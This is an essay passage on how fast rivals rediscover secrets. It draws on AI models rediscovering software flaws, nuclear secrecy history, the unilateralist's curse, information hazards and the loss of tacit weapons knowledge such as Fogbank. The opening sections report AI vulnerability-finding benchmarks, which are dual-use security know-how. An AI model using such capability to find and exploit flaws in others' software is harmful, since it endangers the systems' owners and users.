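Since 2017, people have started using AI tools to find software flaws. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that different people using similar AI tools were reporting the same flaw every day, "something that never happened before". Another kernel developer, greg k-h (2026), said that duplicates were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. If "every day" means about one duplicate a day, 10 to 20% of reports are duplicates. That is near the 2017 figures for browsers and phones, but the duplicates now arrive within days instead of months. Someone in the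 same discussion proposed treating any flaw that an AI model finds as already public.

In most controlled tests, newer models rediscover more flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested AI models on old source code containing 21 flaws that people had since repaired. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. The newer models recalled some of these flaws from their training data. Of the nine flaws that no model recognised, the models found zero, one and five respectively, which is still an improvement, though the sample is very small.

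The experiment also measured how much a hint helped. When Claude Mythos 5 had only the code, its best method found 11 of the 21 flaws. When the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow, the same method found 20, and another method went from 8 to all 21. The hint gave the model more than proof that a flaw existed, because it also indicated what kind to look for. But a rival who watches a weapon being used may learn something similar.

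Searchers can catch up without the best model. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models from below the frontier on 95 flaws that AI had found first, and together they rediscovered 84. Three inexpensive models found 70 of them for $66. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported lower success rates on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. With three attempts at each flaw, GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

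Other evidence, however, suggests that independent searches often find different flaws. The security firm Echo had three leading models examine the same three pieces of software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that only one model found 100 of the 121 possible flaws. But each model ran just once, and *HoF-Bench* found that a single run typically recovers only 68% of what the same model finds in four. Many of the 121 may also not have been real flaws. Unit 42, the research arm of another security company, said that its AI system had found 14,090 flaws in two months. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that only 85 of them, fewer than 1%, matched anything in the public record at the time of the check, and that most of those became public two to eight weeks after the system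 found them. But the company has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot confirm the total, and other groups may hold the same flaws without having published them.

Much depends on how the first discoverer found the flaw. *PROBE* (2026) compared repeated searches by AI agents with flaws that human maintainers had fixed. Within each type of flaw, the findings of two runs of the same agent typically overlapped about six times as much as either run's findings overlapped with the humans'. Different models also tended to find the same flaws. If all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found a flaw, another model had an 87% chance of finding it, against 5% if none of them had. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared an AI system at Google with a fuzzer, an older kind of tool that feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes. Over six months the two shared only 25% of their findings. Groß thought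 this figure was too low, and special experiments gave about 60%. Presumably engineers fix whatever one tool reports before the other can find it, which is another case of Merton's problem of the abandoned second discovery.

None of this gives an annual rate to compare with those from 2017. But it does suggest that a flaw one AI model finds easily will not stay secret for long, perhaps only for days if many people are searching the same code. A flaw that took unusual human skill to find may still stay secret for years, though there are fewer such flaws each time the models improve.

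### Bombs and centrifuges

Unlike a flaw, which is only information, a weapon also has to be built. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory tested whether outsiders could work out the design, in the Nth Country Experiment. It hired a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates, gave them no secret information, and asked them to design an atomic bomb from published sources. When they described a test they wanted to run, experts told them what would have happened. The physicists finished after about three person-years of work spread over two and a half years, and the laboratory later told them that their design would probably have worked.

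This is strong evidence that keeping the design secret would not have held back a competent country for long. It is weaker evidence about how long reinventing the bomb would have taken, because the physicists knew that it worked and had two decades of published nuclear science. They also didn't have to produce the uranium or plutonium, which is the most difficult step according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). They didn't have to manufacture anything, so they never needed the tacit knowledge that comes from trial and error. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had all the materials and plenty of information but kept losing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, until they traced the fault to how technicians were handling the parts. The problem probably delayed them by weeks rather than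 years.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or restricted materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. The remaining barrier was organisational. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because they could not run a research programme. In a report that the National Security Archive published in 2012, more than fifty years after it was written, an American government contractor judged that a small secret plant would not be too difficult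 to build.

However, a country that could have built centrifuges alone may still have had outside help. Wood, Glaser and Kemp trace how centrifuge technology leaked from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Carrigan notes that Iraqi scientists used the specifications in a 1960 report by Gernot Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer. She also found that successful nuclear states nearly always sent some of their first scientists to train abroad. The later programmes were therefore independent in that local people did the work, but few started from nothing. The countries Kemp studied had also all chosen to try building centrifuges, so his sample cannot show how often capable states make that choice. Most of the countries that succeeded, including Italy and Sweden, did not build bombs.

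### The number of rivals

A holder with several rivals has to worry about the first to succeed. If each of N rivals independently has a chance p of building the technology in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten rivals at 3% each, this is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. The chance that at least one of the ten has succeeded reaches 50% in a little over two years, compared with about 23 years for a single rival, and is 78% after five years.

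This limits the value of persuading a few rivals to stay out. If a pledge by the holder led three of the ten to lose interest, the yearly chance would fall only from 26% to 19%. Lowering every rival's chance from 3% to 1% would bring it down to about 10%, so withholding an existence proof, which affects every rival, could do more. RAND's 5.7% should not be used in the formula as a single rival's chance, because it already covers everyone who was searching and published.

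The assumption of independence is often wrong. Rivals may all lack the same idea, as Soviet and American physicists did before 1951, and then ten programmes may be hardly more likely than one to succeed in a given year. Once the idea is within reach, perhaps because of a new tool or a published result, several may succeed together, just as the AI models keep finding the same flaws. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of a first success when rivals are alike, and it does not account for the possibility that a second and third will follow almost at once.

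### The unilateralist's curse

Rivals also have to want the technology. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to judgement instead of ability. Suppose several people could each take a step that affects everybody, and all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If the step is in fact harmful, p is now the chance that any one person wrongly thinks it beneficial. When the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, p is about 16%, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

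One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start the British project. Another example is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which governments kept secret until the late 1970s. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harming democracy.

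The unilateralist's curse makes a sole holder's renunciation less effective, because even if a dozen rivals agree that the technology should not exist, a thirteenth may build it. Armstrong (2016) argues that if most cities could afford to start cooling the climate artificially, one almost certainly would, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. The model also leaves out rivals' self-interest, which presumably makes them more willing to go ahead. But the curse also gives the holder reason to doubt its own wish to build. If others could have built the technology and chose not to, the holder may be the one who made the largest error in judging it.

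Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should ask how good the step would be if everyone else had judged it to be bad. In one version of their model, the estimated value needed to justify acting rises from zero for someone alone to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later reply, stresses that people who reason this way largely escape the problem, as the original article partly recognises. But it can be hard to know what others' restraint means. No other country had built a hydrogen bomb in 1949, but none had yet been able to, so the Americans could not treat this as evidence about whether building one was wise.

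The curse also threatens any agreement that everyone has to join. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can block a plan, the most pessimistic party decides, so good plans fail too often. If ten states each had a 90% chance of signing a joint pledge like the one Fermi and Rabi proposed, and decided independently, all ten would sign only about 35% of the time.

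## How secrecy delays rivals and how it fails

A rival rarely has to reinvent everything, because some of the first holder's knowledge usually gets out. The effort to keep the atomic bomb secret is the best-documented attempt to prevent this. Physicists began hiding their results before any government asked them to, and historians can now compare what the Americans hid with what Germany and the Soviet Union knew.

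### The physicists' pact of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s. He imagined an element whose atoms, when struck by one particle, would release two, which would strike more atoms, and so on. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists took little notice, partly because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

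In January 1939 Szilard heard that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom with a neutron. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. He asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, to keep such research secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down the remote possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that it would happen.

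Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the only one besides Columbia's testing whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without one, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that it does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and agreed to delay their own papers. At the end of March Szilard and his friends asked Joliot to join them. Under the plan, journals would record the date they received each paper, so that nobody lost credit, but would not print it. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results. Niels Bohr, the most respected nuclear theorist, went along although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military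 experts.

Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and his group needed the credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and they expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They were also influenced by an American news service's false report that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery, which made the secret seem to be out.

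Columbia then gave up and published. Szilard had wanted to keep withholding results, arguing that Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. His argument was reasonable, but nobody tested it. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and Weart thinks it may have done the same in the Soviet Union. He calls the failure of the pact disastrous. However, secrecy would have held back Britain as well as Germany, and British research later convinced the Americans they could build a bomb in time for the war.

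### The withheld graphite result

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors and then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi's measurement suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to comply. That June, after two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing paper without noticing its connection to fission, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, and without the government taking part, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on the subject.

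Weart suggested that Fermi's silence might have changed the course of the war. German scientists concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare substance they never got enough of.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject this explanation in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They accept that the German physicist Walther Bothe overestimated the absorption in January 1941, but they calculate that his graphite was too impure for a practical reactor. In its review of February 1942, the German army mentioned the impurities and judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. The raw material, coke, was also so scarce that steelmakers could not get enough. The Americans struggled with impure graphite too, until they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

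Park and colleagues have the better evidence, because they recalculated the wartime measurements and translated the German reports. Publishing Fermi's figure would have suggested to the Germans that Bothe's graphite sample was at fault. But Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had already predicted almost the same figure, and within months another German physicist traced part of the absorption to impurities. The figure might still have encouraged them to look for better coke, but their main graphite supplier had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940, three months before Fermi made his measurement.

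The silence may have done more to mislead Britain. French scientists who escaped there in 1940 favoured heavy water, and for some time the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov noticed

In June 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague reported in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. No American responded. York later wrote that this silence helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States had a large secret project.

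Flerov looked through foreign journals again in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes this as one of a series of letters he sent to scientists and officials in 1941 and 1942.

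Flerov's discovery was only one of several reasons for Stalin's government to start the small atomic project it set up during the war. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, reports that a spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. Open publication had prompted proposals even earlier. In February 1941 the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the government to organise work on the military use of atomic energy, relying on research papers that had mostly appeared abroad. Flerov's letter probably helped most by supporting what the spies had reported, because he had reached the same conclusion from public sources.

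Physicists could have made the gap in their publications less conspicuous. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but a subject that had filled the journals in 1939 had almost vanished from them by 1942, along with the names of the people who had written about it. Even so, only someone who was looking would notice the gap. German scientists could have, but according to The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, which reports the historian Alex Wellerstein's views, the Germans thought nobody could build a bomb during the war and so did not look for an American one.

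### After Hiroshima

When the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it revealed to every government what *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) calls the biggest secret of all: an atomic bomb was possible, and others with the same knowledge and resources could make one too.

Stalin probably already knew about the American project through his spies, but Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a book review, states that he made the Soviet project a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, when he set up a special committee on 20 August. The end of the war also freed people and money, so the bombing was not the only reason for the timing. Still, the timing suggests that proof that a weapon works can matter even to a rival with good spies, because a secret report that somebody is trying to build a weapon is weaker evidence than a destroyed city.

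In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report forecast that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first demonstrated the weapon. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project, was much less worried. He thought the Soviet Union lacked the engineers and industry to make the materials, and he told a public meeting in December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for his generation's grandchildren.

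Within days of Hiroshima, the American government itself released the Smyth Report, a technical history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists eagerly read a Russian translation. According to Shapin, officials reasoned that everything in it was already common knowledge among experts, bound to come out soon, or inessential to building a bomb. The report also showed the project's scientists what they could safely discuss.

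*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania used the Smyth Report to find out more than the government had intended. They had worked on radar during the war and knew no atomic secrets. In the autumn of 1945 they gave each other seminars based on the report and prewar publications, and wrote up the results as a book. One chapter described, in simplified form, the approach used in the Nagasaki bomb, which the report had left out and the government still treated as secret.

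They submitted the book for review, and an official accused them of seeing classified reports. They answered that one suspicious figure came from the *New York Times* and one suspicious word from a dictionary. A naval officer who had worked on the bomb thought they might have tested their guesses on friends from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. If he was right, their work drew partly on leaked information, but he gave no proof. They agreed to remove the section on bomb design, and the book came out in late 1948, but by then it looked out of date.

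Their work supports the scientists who said in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept", but only about the general design. They did not have to produce any uranium or plutonium, and neither did the Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment twenty years later. Winston Churchill told the Commons in November 1945 that the Americans should guard their practical production methods, which had been enormously expensive to develop. Scientists could not hand these over as a few formulas.

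### How much time secrecy bought

The next table compares the date of each country's first test with the rough date its government committed to building a bomb. These commitments are hard to date exactly, particularly for France, whose governments approached the decision in stages.

| Country | Commitment | First test | Time from commitment to test | Time after first American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
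| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | About 3 years | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | Nearly 6 years | 7 years |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | About 5 years | Nearly 15 years |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | Nearly 10 years | 19 years |

The last column does not measure how long secrecy delayed China and France. For about half of China's nineteen-year wait, and almost two-thirds of France's wait of nearly fifteen years, the government had not yet decided to build a bomb. Once committed, Britain, France and China took between five and ten years, partly because of poverty and a lack of uranium. The second and third countries in the table also had people who had worked on the wartime project or spied on it, and China had Soviet help until 1959. The table therefore cannot show how long a country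 would have needed if American secrecy had been perfect.

The Soviet case allows a better estimate because historians know much of what leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed information to Soviet intelligence throughout the project. The head of the Soviet programme received a detailed plan of the Nagasaki bomb in October 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that Fuchs and the other spies saved it roughly two or three years. A US congressional committee had estimated in 1951 that espionage saved at least eighteen months.

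There are reasons to prefer the lower figure. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951, although by then they had also learnt from building the copy. Their work was also limited by the supply of uranium, which stolen plans could not increase. Soviet participants said that uranium seized in Germany and its neighbours at the end of the war saved them at least a year. If mining and factory production determined how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb, perfect secrecy might have extended the American monopoly by only one or two years.

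British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and their government expected to go on sharing the results, but the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this. The act created a legal category called "restricted data" that covered practically everything about atomic weapons and the production of their materials, whoever had discovered it. People who passed such data to a foreign country, intending to harm the United States or help that country, could face the death penalty.

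A small group of British cabinet ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. Britain took nearly six years, compared with the Soviet Union's four, although several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This suggests that money and priority mattered more than access to secrets. The McMahon Act also seems poorly aimed, because it cut off an ally that built the bomb anyway, and Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets the most useful design information before it passed. Fuchs also worked on the British programme until the British arrested him in 1950.

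### How censorship can confirm a secret

The Pennsylvania manuscript gave officials a problem they never fully solved. Norris Bradbury, then the head of Los Alamos, pointed out that the government could not request particular deletions without revealing which guesses were correct. If it approved the book, readers might also take that as confirmation. He advised the government to say only that the book did not involve the project's work. This became the usual policy, but officials departed from it in 1979.

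Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* (2008) describes how Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist, set out to discover the secret of the hydrogen bomb. York's 1976 book on the bomb's history had given him the idea by mentioning that one central technical fact was still secret. Morland spent about two years reading public sources and talking to scientists and former laboratory staff, and then wrote an article for *The Progressive*.

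The government went to court in March 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article. A senior official swore that it might "materially shorten the development time" of hydrogen bombs for a country that lacked them, and a judge granted a temporary ban. Readers of the article would have had no way of knowing whether an amateur had got the physics right until three cabinet secretaries told the court, in effect, that he had. In *The Holocaust Bomb* (Morland, 1999), Morland recalls the government arguing that the secret had three essential elements. One was already visible in encyclopedia drawings. The government also accidentally released classified documents during the case. When a newspaper printed somebody else's account of the secret, officials dropped the lawsuit, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

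Morland argues that events proved the government wrong, since the same five countries had hydrogen bombs more than twenty years later. Wellerstein also finds that no other country built one during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country needs fission bombs before it can make a hydrogen bomb, and very few countries were in a position to use the article. North Korea was not one of them, but it claimed a successful hydrogen bomb test in 2017, and nobody outside the country can say whether publications like Morland's saved it any time.

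The secret was kept from the public much longer than from rival governments. American magazines first printed it twenty-eight years after Teller and Ulam had their idea, and by then the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all worked it out or obtained it. In 1970 a Pentagon panel, whose report Morland carried with him, had concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years.

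### Types of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes six ways the information can travel, four of which apply here.

- A data hazard comes from specific details. The bomb plan that reached Moscow in October 1945 is an example.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. Szilard was worried about this when he tried to hide the possibility of a chain reaction.
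- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that they could already have found. York created one by mentioning the missing fact, and the government created a larger one by suing.
- A signalling hazard comes from behaviour that reveals something hidden about the person or group concerned. Bostrom mostly has social behaviour in mind, but the American physicists' silence fits the definition fairly well.

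The other two are template hazards, where people imitate an example, and evocation hazards, where a vivid presentation provokes a harmful response. Template hazards apply to nuclear weapons because a country that builds a bomb provides an example of what a great power does. According to Wellerstein, after China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, President de Gaulle asked whether France was going to be the only nuclear power without one.

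A holder that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Breit's committee prevented data and idea hazards by stopping publication, but this created the gap in the literature that Flerov noticed. An existence proof can belong to more than one type. The bombing of Hiroshima spread the idea of an atomic bomb to people who had never heard of it, but for physicists who already had the idea, it mainly removed doubt that such a bomb could be built.

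### The costs, and the case for a short delay

Secrecy also prevents people from checking the holder's decisions. Groves worried that Congress would cut off the Manhattan Project's money if too many members knew about it, and only seven had been officially told shortly before the bomb was ready. Truman learnt the details only when he became president. During the debate over the hydrogen bomb, the public did not hear two arguments against building it. Wellerstein notes that officials privately discussed how American cities, clustered on the coasts, were more vulnerable to such a weapon than Soviet ones. They also knew that making it would slow the production of atomic bombs.

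Secrecy also slows the holder's own researchers. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had to persuade him that leading scientists needed to discuss problems across departments. After Fuchs's arrest, the search for disloyal scientists made it harder to recruit talented people just as the government wanted a hydrogen bomb. According to Shapin, the American classification system cost almost $17 billion in 2016.

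Secrecy can also slow defences, because people outside the secret do not know what to prepare for. In the 1970s several American students, most famously John Aristotle Phillips of Princeton, tried to show that they could design a nuclear weapon from published information. They hoped to persuade the government to guard uranium and plutonium more carefully. Similarly, a government that keeps a software flaw secret also leaves its own citizens' computers open to attack.

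Defenders of secrecy can accept that rivals may work out an idea for themselves. The official who asked the Pennsylvania physicists to cut their book said that the War Department would prefer potential enemies to do just that. Wellerstein, who is much more critical of secrecy, said in a podcast interview quoted by The National Interest that it may do little more than "slow things down a little bit", and that direct limits on weapons development would be better. But such limits take time to arrange, and a small delay may be enough to avoid a particular danger. If Holloway's dates are right, Stalin would not have had a bomb without the spies when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Some historians think that having one made him bolder, though the communist victory in China and his reading of American intentions also influenced him.

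A delay is also easier to justify if the holder knows what it is waiting for. Someone who hides a software flaw for two weeks while engineers repair it knows when the secret will stop mattering. Szilard's secret likewise needed to last only until Germany lost the war. After 1945, however, the American government tried to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, a rival it expected to face indefinitely. It could have used its four years as the sole holder to reach an agreement on international control, but the talks had stalled by the end of 1946.

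## Whether a weapon can be forgotten

A holder that gives up a technology still has the people who built it and the papers they wrote. For some years, only its intentions keep it from rebuilding. A promise never to rebuild would be more credible if rebuilding became harder over time. Many experts assume that nuclear weapons cannot become harder to rebuild, because nobody can undo a discovery.

### The case for uninvention

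In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. The article was reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

The argument that a weapon can be forgotten starts from the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words, diagrams or computer files, and it survives as long as somebody keeps a copy. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, as when a child learns to ride a bicycle, and it can die out if people stop practising. Some archaeologists believe they have relearnt how Stone Age people made flint tools, but they had no instructions to follow and cannot be sure their method is the old one.

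If building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, documents will not be enough to rebuild them once the designers and production workers have gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that losing this knowledge might take a pause of about two generations. A country could still rebuild the weapon after that, but the work would be closer to reinventing it than to copying it. They saw no reason in principle why reinvention should be easier than the original invention.

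Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that leading physicists badly underestimated the work needed at Los Alamos. By April 1943 the physics was advanced enough for Robert Serber to explain the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once somebody had made the plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of the hardest problems had turned out to be in engineering. This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit, since engineers and metallurgists can write down much of what they know. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that historians had not looked closely at this question.

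They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured result. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the program. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not. Others said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

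Some of the interviewees had a motive to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and judgement comes partly from testing. However, neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had reason to defend their programs, denied that tacit knowledge mattered. A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact modern weapons with little margin for error, whereas larger and simpler designs tolerate more error.

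### What other countries had to relearn

Having another country's plans was not enough to make building a bomb much faster. Even with Fuchs's plans, Soviet scientists took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, and Britain took longer still with Los Alamos veterans on its staff. Yuli Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work. An official questioned his request for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, but the work eventually required many times that number.

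American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a bomb design it had already tested, but Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to make it work. Iraq bought much specialised Western equipment and had plenty of computing power and programs relevant to weapons design, yet the programme it began in the mid-1970s had not produced a bomb by 1991. One reason was that Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, but Iraq also lacked skilled people.

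Other parts of the record fit the argument less well. The first foreign tests all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if each country had to rediscover a difficult craft. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did fail in its first two tests in 1953 despite having access to the Los Alamos documents, but it had deliberately chosen a different kind of design. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters less at that stage.

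The dates are also hard to interpret, because these countries had to produce uranium or plutonium as well as design a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot say how long the design work alone would have taken. Khariton's recollection must also be weighed against Holloway's estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years. The two are compatible if the stolen plans mainly told Soviet scientists which approach to choose and left them to do most of the work. A former nuclear power with good records would be in a similar position once its experts had died, so rebuilding would probably take years rather than months.

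### Fogbank

These countries were all learning for the first time, but the United States lost a skill it had once had. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed a classified material code-named Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

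According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA anticipated the problem and planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant started work about a year late, partly because of an unrealistic schedule and disagreements over safety rules. The agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a cheaper, simpler substitute only at a late stage. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, about 3% of the estimated $2.1 billion it spent on refurbishing warheads from 2003 to 2008.

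The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* said the delay appeared to confirm that expertise was disappearing as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the evidence did not support the newspaper's conclusions about the health of the American nuclear complex, and that the newspaper had misdescribed the reasons for the delay. The auditors' findings partly support the second objection. GAO thought the NNSA might have avoided the delay if it had carried out its own plan. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *W76 Life Extension Project* had already warned in May 2006 that the agency was cutting planned work and postponing tests. But the NNSA itself recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank.

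So a nuclear power can forget how to make an important material in about twenty years, even while it keeps its laboratories open. The one-year delay probably understates how long relearning took, because the NNSA had already allowed time for it. A country that had closed its laboratories might have to recover many such skills at once, with few experienced people to ask. But it may not need to recover a lost skill if it can find another way to do the same job, as the late substitute shows.

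### Advantages of building a second time

A country returning to nuclear weapons after the experts had died would still know that they work and roughly which approaches had succeeded. The same kind of knowledge saved the early Soviet project a good deal of effort, because it could safely concentrate on plutonium at first, without building up uranium production equally fast.

Computers have also improved. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that by the mid-1990s a buyer could cheaply get a machine as fast as those in the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s. They used Iraq to show that machines do not replace skilled people. But Iraq started without experience, while a former nuclear power could at least check its calculations against its old test results.

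Some of the skill also survives outside weapons laboratories. Engineers in the nuclear power industry handle similar materials and study similar reactions, and people who work with conventional explosives have other relevant experience. A state that gives up its bombs but keeps its reactors will therefore lose this skill more slowly than one that gives up both.

A rebuilding state might also be satisfied with a crude weapon. The well-documented programmes all treated their first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal, so they may have done more work than a crude weapon requires. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could make a crude bomb with readily available equipment. Teller dismissed the secret garage-built bomb as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which stressed that the builders would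 need specialists in several fields and practical experience of handling the materials. The question remains open, because nobody is known to have tried and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced only a design on paper.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted most of these points. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. They thought uninvention would also require strict control of uranium and plutonium, and governments that no longer wanted the weapons. If all this made rebuilding slow enough, other countries might detect the attempt before it succeeded.

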